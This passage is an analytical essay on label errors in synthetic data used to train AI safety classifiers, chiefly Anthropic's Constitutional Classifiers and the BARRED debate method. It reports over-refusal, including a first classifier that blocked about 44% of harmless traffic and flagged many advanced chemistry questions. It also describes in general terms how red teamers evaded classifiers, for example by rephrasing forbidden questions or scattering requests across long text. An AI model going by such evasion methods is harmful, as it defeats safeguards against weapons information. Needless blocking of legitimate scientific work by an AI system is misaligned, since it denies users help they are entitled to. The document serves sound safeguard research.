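The process starts with a constitution, which here means two lists of topics, far less detailed than Cisco's specifications. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on them. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as soap, batteries and school lab procedures, and everyday requests, such as gardening advice. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing and counterfeiting, because the classifier should detect only chemical weapons content. Under this rule, "harmless" is the correct label for a request to hack into a hospital, though it would be wrong in a dataset for a general safety classifier.

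A "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, writes prompts on all these topics. It then writes harmful and harmless replies to each prompt. A second model looks for accidental refusals among the prompts and replies, and the researchers remove them.

The researchers then augment the data by translating and paraphrasing examples, varying the standing instructions that come before a conversation, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. They also add pools of benign text, some of it from contractors, to teach the classifier what ordinary use looks like. Some versions of the training set include attacks from automated red teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones. The researchers then fine-tune Claude models on the resulting data.

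For the main body of synthetic data, the paper describes no step in which a person or a model checks whether each example's label is correct. The refusal filter checks for only one kind of label error. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, includes a broader check. As with *SingGuard-NSFA*, the team drops synthetic examples when a second model's judgment differs from the intended label.

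### Refusals and empty answers

Helpful-only models still refuse sometimes. Suppose a developer requests 10,000 harmful replies and 10,000 harmless ones, and the model refuses 300 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Only 300 of the 20,000 labels (1.5%) are wrong, but 97% of the refusals are labelled "harmful", so a classifier could learn to treat an apology followed by "I can't help with that" as harmful. It would then block the main model's refusals, including those that go on to offer safe advice.

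A filter that removes 95% of all refusals would leave about 15 labelled "harmful" and perhaps one labelled "harmless". There would be far fewer errors, but nearly all the remaining refusals would still be mislabelled. A developer can lower that proportion by adding correctly labelled refusals. With 1,000 of those, the 15 errors would make up about 1.5% of refusals. Ant Group's team does something similar by pairing unsafe prompts both with harmful replies and with refusals or safe alternatives. Anthropic's benign pools may have served the same purpose, but "Constitutional Classifiers" does not state whether they contained refusals.

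Some replies sound cooperative but are vague or answer a different question, so a filter for refusals would let them through. Sharma and colleagues advise other developers to remove off-topic replies as well and call this step crucial, though they note that not all their practical advice rests on controlled experiments.

### Augmented copies

Augmented copies keep the original's label even if their meaning has changed. To check for such changes in their test prompts, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only Claude answer the original question and the transformed one, and discarded the transformed prompt if the two answers did not overlap enough. They state that the transformations used on the training data preserve meaning, but report no such check.

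The paper's red-teaming results suggest that a request can easily lose its meaning when it is rewritten. In the exercise, 183 active participants tried to break the first system for cash prizes, and one of the most successful strategies was to rephrase a forbidden question as an innocuous one. When the researchers gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safeguards, only about 16% produced an answer with at least half the expected harmful detail. They think the rate was so low because participants had changed what the questions meant.

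Those participants were trying to get past a classifier, so routine paraphrasing should alter meaning less often, but the errors would probably run in the same direction. If a question about a weapon loses one important detail, it can become an ordinary science question, whereas a gardening question is unlikely to become a weapons question by accident. This drift would leave harmless science questions labelled "harmful" and cause false positives for scientists and students.

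Disguising a request can also make the reply less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks that scatter a request across a longer text and obscure the answer. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one of the jailbreaks and 49% with the other. The constitution covers any conversation on the listed topics, so an inaccurate answer about making a weapon still breaks it. If an answer is so garbled that it no longer concerns weapons, it doesn't break the constitution but would still keep the harmful label taken from the generating instruction.

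The benefits of augmentation seem to have outweighed any label noise it added. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally detected more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate as the number of transformations grew.

### Everything in code counts as harmful

Some harmless text is labelled "harmful" by design. The prompt classifier learns to block any attempt to set up coded communication with Claude. It is instructed to flag every conversation that teaches the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the messages contain, and to flag anything completely unintelligible. This rule would flag a novelist's conversation teaching Claude the grammar of an invented language.

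These labels follow the written rule, so they aren't noise, but they are still false positives with respect to the system's purpose. Neither a refusal filter nor a second judge working from the same rule would remove them. Anthropic accepted them because the classifier that read replies had no access to the prompt, so it could not interpret an answer in a code that the user had just defined.

The follow-up system weakens that reason by replacing the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the prompt. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the existing prompt classifier already worked well in this role and used it without special retraining, so the rule against codes presumably still applied. They do not report how many harmless conversations the rule blocks.

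### Harmless openings with a harmful label

A classifier that reads a reply as it appears has to decide before it has seen the end. The training data has only one label for each complete text, and Sharma and colleagues applied that label to every prefix, meaning the first word, the first two words and so on. (Strictly, these are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.) For a text of T tokens, the loss that training minimises is

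L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, …, T.

Here y is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the complete text is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln pₖ when y is 1 and −ln(1 − pₖ) when y is 0, so a confident wrong estimate produces a large loss. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It limits how far training changes the underlying language model, and λ sets its weight.

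Take two invented texts of ten sentences, and count each sentence as one step. Both open with the same two sentences about the history of the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Text A continues with more history, and text B turns to production instructions. The shared opening is harmless, but it gets the label 0 in A and 1 in B. At each of the first two steps, the classifier has to choose one estimate p for both texts, and the combined cost is

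−ln p − ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39. The sensible estimate of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.62. If the generator had written nine harmful texts with this opening for every harmless one, the loss would be lowest at p = 0.9, and the classifier might cut off a harmless history lesson after two sentences.

An estimate of 0.5 is accurate for the training data, where half the texts with this opening turn harmful, but that share depends on the mix the developer generated. If one in 10,000 such texts turned harmful in real use, the right estimate there would be 0.0001.

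Sharma and colleagues partly corrected for this. During training, they gradually replaced the estimate at each step with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works, because once it has stopped a reply it cannot take the decision back. It also makes early alarms more expensive. In text A, a high estimate in the opening now counts against the classifier at all ten steps. In text B, a low estimate in the opening costs something at only two steps, because the classifier can raise it when the instructions begin. If the classifier judges the later sentences perfectly, the cost of the opening's estimate becomes

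−2 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1/6, or about 0.17. The wrong label still pulls the estimate up, but much less than before.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label each sentence in 12,677 harmful replies to harmful prompts. The model labelled only 46% of the sentences harmful, so giving each sentence the label of its reply would mislabel more than half of them. The share of mislabelled prefixes could be much lower, because a prefix remains harmful once it contains one harmful sentence. If only the second sentence of a ten-sentence reply is harmful, nine sentences would be mislabelled, but only one of the ten sentence-level prefixes would be. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, unsafe replies in existing datasets usually become harmful near the start.

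Developers have tried two ways to address the problem. The first is to find the point at which a text becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers Alibaba's family of guard models, describes a method that has a model continue the text from each prefix several times and checks how often the result is unsafe. Because some models produce harmful content from almost any starting point, a judge then reads the flagged prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what follows. The harmful label applies only from the first token whose prefix fails both checks. Generating and judging so many continuations takes a lot of compute.

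Cunningham and colleagues used a method that needs fewer resources, keeping the crude labels but changing how much each one counts. They used it to train a probe, a simple classifier that works on Claude's internal activity instead of its text. At each step the probe produces a score z, which is negative when it classifies the text as harmless and positive when it classifies it as harmful. The loss at that step is weighted in proportion to exp(z/τ), with τ set to 1.

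In the example, suppose the probe scores every harmless sentence −4 and every harmful one +4, and text B stays harmful after its opening. The two opening sentences together then receive 0.008% of the weight in text B, so their wrong label has almost no effect. In text A all ten sentences score −4, so the same opening receives 20% of the weight, with the right label. A false alarm in a harmless text gets a high score and therefore a high weight, so training strongly discourages it.

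Tests inside and outside Anthropic support this method. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the weighted loss, combined with averaging scores over 16 tokens, let fewer attacks through than the 2025 approach of taking the highest estimate so far. Ant Group's researchers reimplemented the weighted loss and compared it with one that weights all tokens equally, using the same data and base model. On 210 replies with human-verified labels, the weighted loss raised AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, from 0.918 to 0.953.

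The Ant Group team also pointed out that a probe's scores mean little early in training, so the method may give a large weight to tokens that scored high by chance. The team's own version weights all tokens almost equally until the scores start to spread out. It reached 0.960 on the verified replies, but the two methods tied at 0.948 when averaged over three test sets, so this weakness may not matter much in practice.

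### Generated attacks that missed the question

Sharma and colleagues' clearest finding about label noise comes from automated red teaming. In their pipeline, a model outlined a long conversation designed to extract an answer to a forbidden question, filled in the outline, and tried it on a target system. An attack counted as successful if other models judged that the reply was not a refusal and was harmful under the definitions given to them.

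Many attacks that passed this test had not obtained an answer to the forbidden question, and some were only loosely related to it. Training on these attacks made the classifiers do worse on the automated tests, and the researchers concluded that the examples had only added noise. Classifiers trained on every attack that passed also refused too many harmless prompts, as one would expect if some examples labelled harmful were harmless.

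To remedy this, the researchers compared each reply with a reference answer, which they got by putting the original, undisguised question to a helpful-only model. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the question, the reference answer and the reply obtained by the attack, asked whether the reply contained enough of the same information, and kept only attacks that passed. This test is stricter than asking whether a reply looks harmful, because a threatening tone or a dangerous-sounding subject is not enough to pass.

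The paper doesn't give the number of attacks that failed the comparison or how far performance had fallen. It reports that generated attacks and the benign queries added to balance them usually made up less than 2% of the training examples. If the share was similar before filtering, a small amount of bad data noticeably hurt performance. That is plausible, because the errors were concentrated in one kind of text, long conversations that come close to a dangerous subject without reaching it.

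If the model that wrote the reference answer misunderstood the question, the filter will reward attacks that produce the same misunderstanding. The judge can also fail as generators do. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports on a public demo in which Claude graded participants' results through a similar comparison. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

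The balancing queries were meant to be harmless questions about harmful subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. While developing the later chemical weapons system, the researchers found that these "benign" examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. They left all the automated red-teaming data out of that system, although they had found that it improved the earlier one.

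### Why false positives fell

The first system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Practically all of those conversations must have been harmless. The researchers had put robustness first and never intended to deploy this version. The later system, which focused on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points compared with Claude alone, or about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic reported in its post that the increase was not statistically significant.

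The two systems covered different subjects, which makes the drop look larger than it was. When the researchers applied their improved method to the original constitution, which covered a broader range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, still a reduction by a factor of 25.

Cleaner labels may have helped the later systems, but the paper gives no way to tell how much, because the researchers made several changes after the first system. They expanded the list of harmless topics, enlarged the training set, added transformations, chose better training settings and switched the classifiers' base model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also moved the thresholds, the scores above which the system blocks a text. For the chemical weapons system, they looked for thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on public test sets below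 fixed limits, such as an increase of 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations. The low false-positive rate on ordinary conversations therefore came partly from these limits, and better training data would mainly increase the number of attacks caught under the same limit.

Dropping the noisy red-teaming data can't explain the fall from 44% to 1.74% either, because both of those systems included such data.

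In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers retrained the chemical weapons classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list but kept the fixed pool of benign text. Including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the examples helping the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds. Without them, harmless queries get higher scores, so the threshold has to rise and more attacks score below it. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless topics also hurt performance, especially for the classifier that reads replies.

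This large gain did not require anyone to correct a label, but adding harmless examples can make existing label errors less damaging. Suppose careless paraphrasing has left 200 ordinary questions about chemical synthesis labelled "harmful", and only 100 such questions are labelled correctly. Two thirds of the labels on these questions are wrong, so the classifier will tend to learn the mistake. If the developer generates 700 more such questions from a harmless topic, all correctly labelled, the wrong share falls to 20%, although all 200 errors remain.

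The remaining false positives were concentrated in advanced science. The chemical weapons system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which range from school to professional level, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are written to be hard even for experts. On 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The researchers selected these conversations by asking a model only whether they were about chemistry, so a few of the blocked ones may have been harmful.

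Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap between MMLU and GPQA to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. Their explanation is supported by the finding that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness. The training data could also explain the gap. Most of the harmless chemistry topics are at a school or household level, while the harmful topics call for technical detail about synthesis and purification, so a classifier could reduce its training loss by treating difficult chemistry in general as suspicious. Both explanations could be true, since a larger model may also need fewer examples to tell a difficult question from a dangerous one. Retraining with graduate-level chemistry on the harmless list would help separate them, but the paper reports no such experiment.

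### What the successor changed

Cunningham and colleagues still generated their training data from a constitution. Their final system monitors every exchange with a probe and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. It then uses both scores together to decide whether to block.

In the probe experiments, the researchers also tried replacing the generation pipeline's fixed "harmful" or "harmless" labels with probabilities of harm from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. These soft labels could in principle correct some errors. For example, if the generator had refused a harmful request, the classifier might give the exchange a probability of 0.1 where the pipeline had recorded a 1. In practice, the probe performed about as well with either kind of label.

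The original labels may have contained few errors that mattered, or the soft labels may have repeated the original errors. The classifier that produced the soft labels was presumably trained on data from the same pipeline, so it would average out scattered errors but reproduce recurring ones. A comparison with labels from people, or from a model unconnected to the pipeline, would be more informative.

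The table shows refusals on Claude traffic for both generations. The first three figures come from Sharma and colleagues, and the other four from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System | Weapons covered | Refusals |
|---|---|---:|
| First system | All four types | About 44% |
| Improved method | All four types | About 1.74% |
| Improved method | Chemical only | 0.38 points above Claude alone |
| Two separate classifiers, rebuilt for comparison | All four types | 0.073% |
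| Exchange classifier | All four types | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | All four types | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | All four types | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the final one. These two figures aren't directly comparable. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. The new system refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems, but it used less compute and red teamers found fewer serious weaknesses in it. The measurements come from different periods, and the systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences between the last four rows may mean little.

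The thresholds again largely determined the refusal rates. For the rebuilt older design and the exchange classifier, the researchers set them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Cisco also used. The 0.050% refusal rate also includes correct refusals. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attack that the system caught, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

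The low overall rate is also a poor measure of the rate for scientists, who make up a small part of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. They suggest generating examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. Ant Group already does something similar with its pairs of risky and harmless texts. For SingProbe, however, one model writes the harmful prompts and another writes the harmless ones, so a classifier might learn to distinguish the two models' writing styles.

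Anthropic's later work on biology shows how much changing the constitution alone can change the labels. The company launched its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the team then consulted experts, rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions were passed to the weaker model. Most of the earlier interventions did not come from labelling errors, because the old rule was broad on purpose. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain, because the new classifier still blocks a margin of probably harmless requests close to the boundary.

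## Debate as a check on generated examples in BARRED

Anthropic's published pipeline took its labels from the generating instruction and, for most of its data, screened only for refusals. *BARRED* starts from the same kind of label but puts every example through a debate between models before training. Arnon Mazza and Elad Levi of Plurai published the method in April 2026. They designed it for rules a single business might need, such as a ban on revealing employees' GPS coordinates, for which labelled data rarely exists. The developer supplies a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples (10 to 30 in the experiments), and no training data is labelled by hand.

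### From a rule to an accepted example

GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, did all the writing, defending and judging in these steps.

1. The model splits the rule into dimensions, which are features that affect whether the rule applies, and lists specific versions of each. For a classifier that detects health advice, one version was an answer that lists a condition's typical symptoms or the body parts it affects. This step adds variety, because a model that gets the same request many times tends to write much the same example.
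2. A program picks a dimension, one of its versions and a target label at random. Both labels are equally likely, so the data comes out roughly balanced.
3. The model writes an example to fit, along with a reason for the label. Its instructions ask for a difficult case close to the boundary.
4. Two judges label the example separately. Both are copies of GPT-5-mini, but one has instructions to be lenient about what counts under the rule, so that it misses little, and the other has instructions to be strict. If both choose the target label, the example enters the training set.
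5. Otherwise there is a second round. Each judge reads the other's answer and the argument of an advocate, another copy of the model that defends the target label and never changes its position. The judges then label the example again.
6. If they still do not both choose the target label, the model rewrites the example to meet their objections, keeping the same target. The new version goes back to the judges. After a set number of failed rewrites, the program discards the example.

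The loop runs until 1,000 examples have passed. Mazza and Levi then fine-tuned small models on them.

In one debate, the example was an explanation of vaccine adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response, and the target label was "no health advice". The lenient judge first counted it as advice, then changed its answer after reading the other two arguments, so the example passed, which seems right. But when the target label is wrong, a judge that correctly objects may face the same pressure from the advocate and the other judge. Debate can also fail to resolve a disagreement. On another example, the two judges swapped labels after reading each other's reasons and still disagreed.

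Mazza and Levi examined 1,350 debates from one of their four tasks, checking whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions. In over 30% of the debates, the judges did not agree on the target label at the start. Some pairs agreed on the opposite label, some stayed split, and some changed their answers in the second round. If these debates produced the usual 1,000 accepted examples, about 350 debates, or 26%, ended in rejection.

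### What the ablation measured

To measure how much debate contributes, Mazza and Levi ran an ablation, in which one part of a system is removed or replaced. They compared debate with using the generated examples unchecked and with self-critique, in which one model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own example. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

| Check on the training data | Human-labelled test | Synthetic test |
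|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-critique | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The paper does not name the task or the model behind these figures. The closest match in its main results is Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, which scored 0.85 and 0.98 on health advice after training on debated examples. The same model scored 0.60 and 0.72 without fine-tuning, so if the match is right, training on the unchecked examples did not improve it.

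The human-labelled tests have between 112 and 200 items, so the 27-point gap between debate and no check has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 points. The benefit is therefore real, but the ablation doesn't show that debating caused it. The debate condition also rewrites and discards examples, and Mazza and Levi did not test the alternative that needs the least compute, a single judge that reads each example once and drops those it disagrees with.

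An accuracy of 0.58 is also surprisingly low. Guessing gets 0.50 on a balanced test, and in the Intel experiment on ticket sorting, flipping 20% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only a few points. Either far more than 20% of the unchecked labels were wrong, or the errors were concentrated in recognisable kinds of text. The second explanation is plausible because the generator had instructions to write hard cases, where a misreading of the rule would matter most.

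### How self-critique can add errors

Mazza and Levi suggest that self-critique did badly because a model with no opponent reinforces its first judgement. This would explain why self-critique fails to help, but not why it does worse than no check. To do worse, it has to add errors, which it could do by rewriting examples.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 examples have the wrong label. The critic applies the same wrong reading of the rule as the writer, so it corrects only 40 of them. It also flags 120 correctly labelled examples near the boundary, and the rewrites move 60 of these across it without changing their labels. The set now has 200 − 40 + 60 = 220 wrong labels. The 60 new errors follow a pattern because they all come from one misreading of the rule.

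The evidence that this happened is weak. The five-point difference between self-critique and no check is about one standard error, and the two tied on the synthetic test. The safer conclusion is that self-critique did not help. Similarly, Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models sometimes made their answers to reasoning problems worse when asked to correct them without outside feedback.

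### The arithmetic of a verification pass

Suppose a judge checks the same 1,000 examples, 200 of which have wrong labels, and rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. That leaves 40 wrong labels and 720 right ones, so label noise falls from 20% to 5.3% (40/760). The judge discards 240 examples, a third of which had the right label.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a theoretical paper on training with generated data, describes any such filter by two numbers: φ, the share of correctly labelled examples that it keeps, and ψ, the share of wrongly labelled ones that it keeps. A perfect filter has φ = 1 and ψ = 0. Here φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.2. One pass multiplies the ratio of wrong to right labels by ψ/φ:

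(200/800) × (0.2/0.9) = 40/720.

A judge that rejects many correct labels can still clean the data well if it rejects a much larger share of the incorrect ones.

A catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. *DKL* (2026), a project on teaching models the contents of books, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rate generated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and kept only those rated 10. This removed 26% and 32% of the two datasets, but only about 71% of the badly formed pairs that people had found. At that catch rate, the judge in the example would leave 58 wrong labels among 778, or 7.5%.

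Adding a second judge and keeping only examples that both accept greatly reduces label noise if the judges err independently. Of the 200 wrong labels, 200 × 0.2² = 8 pass both judges, along with 800 × 0.9² = 648 right ones, so noise falls to 1.2%. If the two judges always err together, noise stays at 5.3%.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Real judges fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where guessing would give 13%. These figures show how alike the models are, but they don't carry over to yes-or-no labels, where two wrong judges always give the same answer. A filter's reliability depends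 on how often both judges are wrong about the same example.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this directly. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts the correlation ρ of k judges into a number of independent votes:

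k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Many items were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

If the two judges' decisions have correlation ρ, both judges accept a share 0.2² + 0.16ρ of the wrong labels and 0.9² + 0.09ρ of the right ones. With ρ = 0.39, about 20 of the 697 labels that both judges accept are wrong, or 2.9%. This is a rough estimate, because Kohli measured the correlation on another task and over all items together, but it suggests that adding a second judge gives a little over half of the improvement that independent judges would give.

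BARRED's judges are two copies of one model, which should make their errors more correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A correlation of 0.53 would leave 25 wrong labels among 711, or 3.5%. Models from different companies are a better choice, but their errors can still be correlated. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of judge, and that paying for the more capable versions did not change this.

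Kohli's panel did no better than its best single judge, but the SynthAVE panel beat every one of its judges. A developer without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel can be a sensible choice even when it does no better than the best one.

Some errors may get past every judge, for instance if they all misread the same clause of a rule. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Suppose that 20 of the 200 wrong labels in the example get past every judge, that each judge still catches 80% of the 200, and that the judges err independently on the other 180.

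| Judges that must all accept | Wrong labels left if all errors are independent | Wrong labels left if every judge accepts the same 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| 2 | 8 of 656 (1.2%) | 22 of 670 (3.3%) |
| 3 | 2 of 585 (0.3%) | 20 of 603 (3.4%) |
| 5 | 0 of 472 (0.0%) | 20 of 492 (4.1%) |
| 10 | 0 of 279 (0.0%) | 20 of 299 (6.7%) |

The judges all miss the same 20 wrong labels, so adding judges can't reduce the number of wrong labels below 20, and two judges already get close to that. A third removes two more wrong labels but also 65 right ones. With ten judges, a larger share of the remaining labels is wrong than with one, because the 20 shared errors stay while the added judges keep removing right labels.

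BARRED's second round also affects these numbers, because it lets judges influence each other. In the example with two independent judges, they split on 64 of the wrong labels and 144 of the right ones. If the objecting judge then accepts the label in half of the cases where it is right and a quarter of those where it is wrong, the second round adds 72 right labels and 16 wrong ones, for a total of 24 wrong among 744, or 3.2%. That is noisier than the 1.2% from a plain vote, but it keeps 88 more examples, many of them presumably borderline. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much easier it is to argue for a right label than for a wrong one, which Mazza and Levi did not measure.

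### Which examples the filter removes

Pairing a lenient judge with a strict one probably makes their errors less alike than those of two identical judges. It also excludes texts that only the lenient judge counts as advice, whichever label they were written for, unless one judge changes its verdict. A text labelled "health advice" must be clearly advice for the strict judge to agree, and a text labelled "no health advice" must be clearly something else for the lenient judge to agree.

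The paper prints four examples that failed the debate, and their rewrites. Two had the wrong label, and the rewrites fixed them. In one, the chatbot revealed the coordinates of three named technicians under the label "not disclosed". In the rewrite, it refused and gave the coordinates of two service centres instead, so the example is still a useful hard case. In the other, a supposedly valid plan relied on a tool that the agent did not have, and the rewrite used only the listed tools.

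The remaining two examples were borderline, and rewriting made them easier. One answer described how the symptoms of bacterial and viral conjunctivitis differ, and the judges stayed split on whether that was health advice. The rewrite dropped the symptoms and only named the types of infection. The other example tested a rule about customers who send the same message three times. A customer asked whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, then whether it lowers the payout, then whether removing bets lowers it. One judge counted these as a single question rephrased. The rewrite replaced one of the three questions with an unrelated one about cashing out early.

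If this is typical, the filter can undo the effect of instructing the generator to write hard cases. Suppose 400 of 1,000 generated examples are borderline, and the filter keeps 95% of the clear ones but only 40% of the borderline ones. The borderline share falls from 40% to 22%, and rewriting replaces the rejected examples with clearer text. The classifier then has few examples from which to learn where the boundary lies, although its users will still send borderline messages.

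The problem of discarding good data along with bad is older than language models. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (2011) filtered a dataset by comparing its labels with the predictions of several trained classifiers. Dropping an example only when every classifier disagreed with its label kept more good data but also more bad. Dropping it when a majority disagreed caught more errors but lost more good examples. They recommended the majority vote for developers with plenty of data. BARRED is stricter than both, because one lasting objection is enough to reject an example. A developer with a generator can produce plenty of data, but new borderline examples face the same judges, so generating more does not replace the borderline examples that were lost.

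*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) shows how quickly stricter filtering shrinks a dataset. The paper filtered examples for the same sentence-comparison task that Kohli used. Using one judge left 16,147 examples, requiring two to agree left 9,312, and requiring three left 6,438. Accuracy rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. The paper measured accuracy on the examples that survived, so part of that gain may come from losing the difficult ones.

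Even a judge that makes no errors can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a simple model that predicts a number and is retrained on its own answers, keeping only those within a set distance of the truth. Shrinking that distance did not always make the retrained model more accurate, because a tighter filter leaves fewer examples and changes which ones remain. When the model's error was large compared with the random variation in its answers, the filter tended to keep cases that the model already handled well. The proofs cover linear regression, so they suggest a risk for safety classifiers but do not predict that it will occur.

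Less strict filters are possible. Ilin and colleagues also had several models vote on each generated example, but they dropped an example labelled "safe" only if the judges contradicted the label with high confidence. This protects harmless texts that look suspicious. They dropped an example labelled "unsafe" whenever the judges failed to confirm the label, so the filter could still remove examples of subtle harm. Other developers keep disputed examples and relabel them with trained models.

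### Why the synthetic tests were easier

In the ablation, the classifier trained on debated examples scored 0.99 on the synthetic test and 0.85 on the human-labelled one. A person had checked every label in the synthetic tests, so wrong labels probably explain little of the gap. But Mazza and Levi used similar procedures to generate those tests and the training data, so both may lack the same borderline cases.

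The main results fit this explanation. All ten models tested, including seven with no BARRED training, scored higher on the synthetic test than on the human-labelled one for health advice and the privacy rule. The other two tasks, counting repeated messages and checking plans, showed no consistent gap. On plans, GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 on the human-labelled test and 0.58 on the synthetic one. Those two tasks have more mechanical rules, so they may have fewer borderline cases to lose.

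The same thing may have happened in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) built a synthetic test set of about 2,300 harmful texts at the software company ServiceNow, keeping a text only if at least two of three models confirmed its intended categories. They called the result a "gold standard". Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.70 on it but 0.42 on BeaverTails, a dataset with human labels. Some of that difference must come from the categories, because the synthetic set uses Llama Guard's own list and BeaverTails does not. But texts on which models agree are also likely to be easy for a model to classify.

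Scores against human labels are therefore the better guide to BARRED, and they are good. On health advice, GPT-5-mini scored 0.73, while the three models in the main results trained on its debated examples scored 0.79 to 0.89. Training may have averaged out GPT-5-mini's scattered mistakes, and the debate may have removed some of the others. On the remaining tasks, the best of these models, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, was about level with GPT-5-mini at 0.87 to 0.96, which is useful because it is much cheaper to run.

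These tests have limits too. For the two rules about conversations, only 34 and 22 cases came from the original benchmark, and Mazza and Levi added the other 214. The scores also don't show whether the students' remaining mistakes come from GPT-5-mini's reading of the rule. Comparing the items that teacher and student both get wrong would help answer that without new labels.

### People and models together in Aegis 2.0

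No person judged BARRED's training examples, so nothing outside GPT-5-mini could correct a misreading of the rule. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used people for the main decision and models for a narrower one. Its dataset, from NVIDIA, has 34,248 samples, about half of them single prompts and half prompts with a reply. Twelve annotators labelled the samples, with at least three judging each one, and they agreed about 74% of the time.

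The annotators labelled whole dialogues. A harmful request that the chatbot refused made the dialogue unsafe but not the reply, so a classifier for replies needed a separate label. If most annotators called a dialogue safe, the reply got the same label. If most called it unsafe, a jury of three language models voted on the reply alone.

This arrangement limits the damage that shared errors can do, because the jury can only clear replies from dialogues that people marked unsafe. It can wrongly clear a reply whose harm the annotators noticed, or fail to clear a harmless refusal, but it cannot mark a reply unsafe when most annotators marked the dialogue safe.

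The classifier trained with the jury's labels reached F1 scores of 0.753 and 0.789 on two tests of replies, compared with 0.511 and 0.521 without them. The gain is large, but the alternative was crude because it counted every reply in an unsafe dialogue as unsafe, including refusals. The jury removed one common error that is easy for a model to spot, so the result is weak evidence that a jury would do as well on borderline replies.

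The tests may also favour the jury. Ghosh and colleagues chose its members and prompts by how closely their labels matched those of the WildGuard classifier, and one of the two tests is WildGuard's own. A classifier trained on the jury's labels therefore starts with an advantage on that test.

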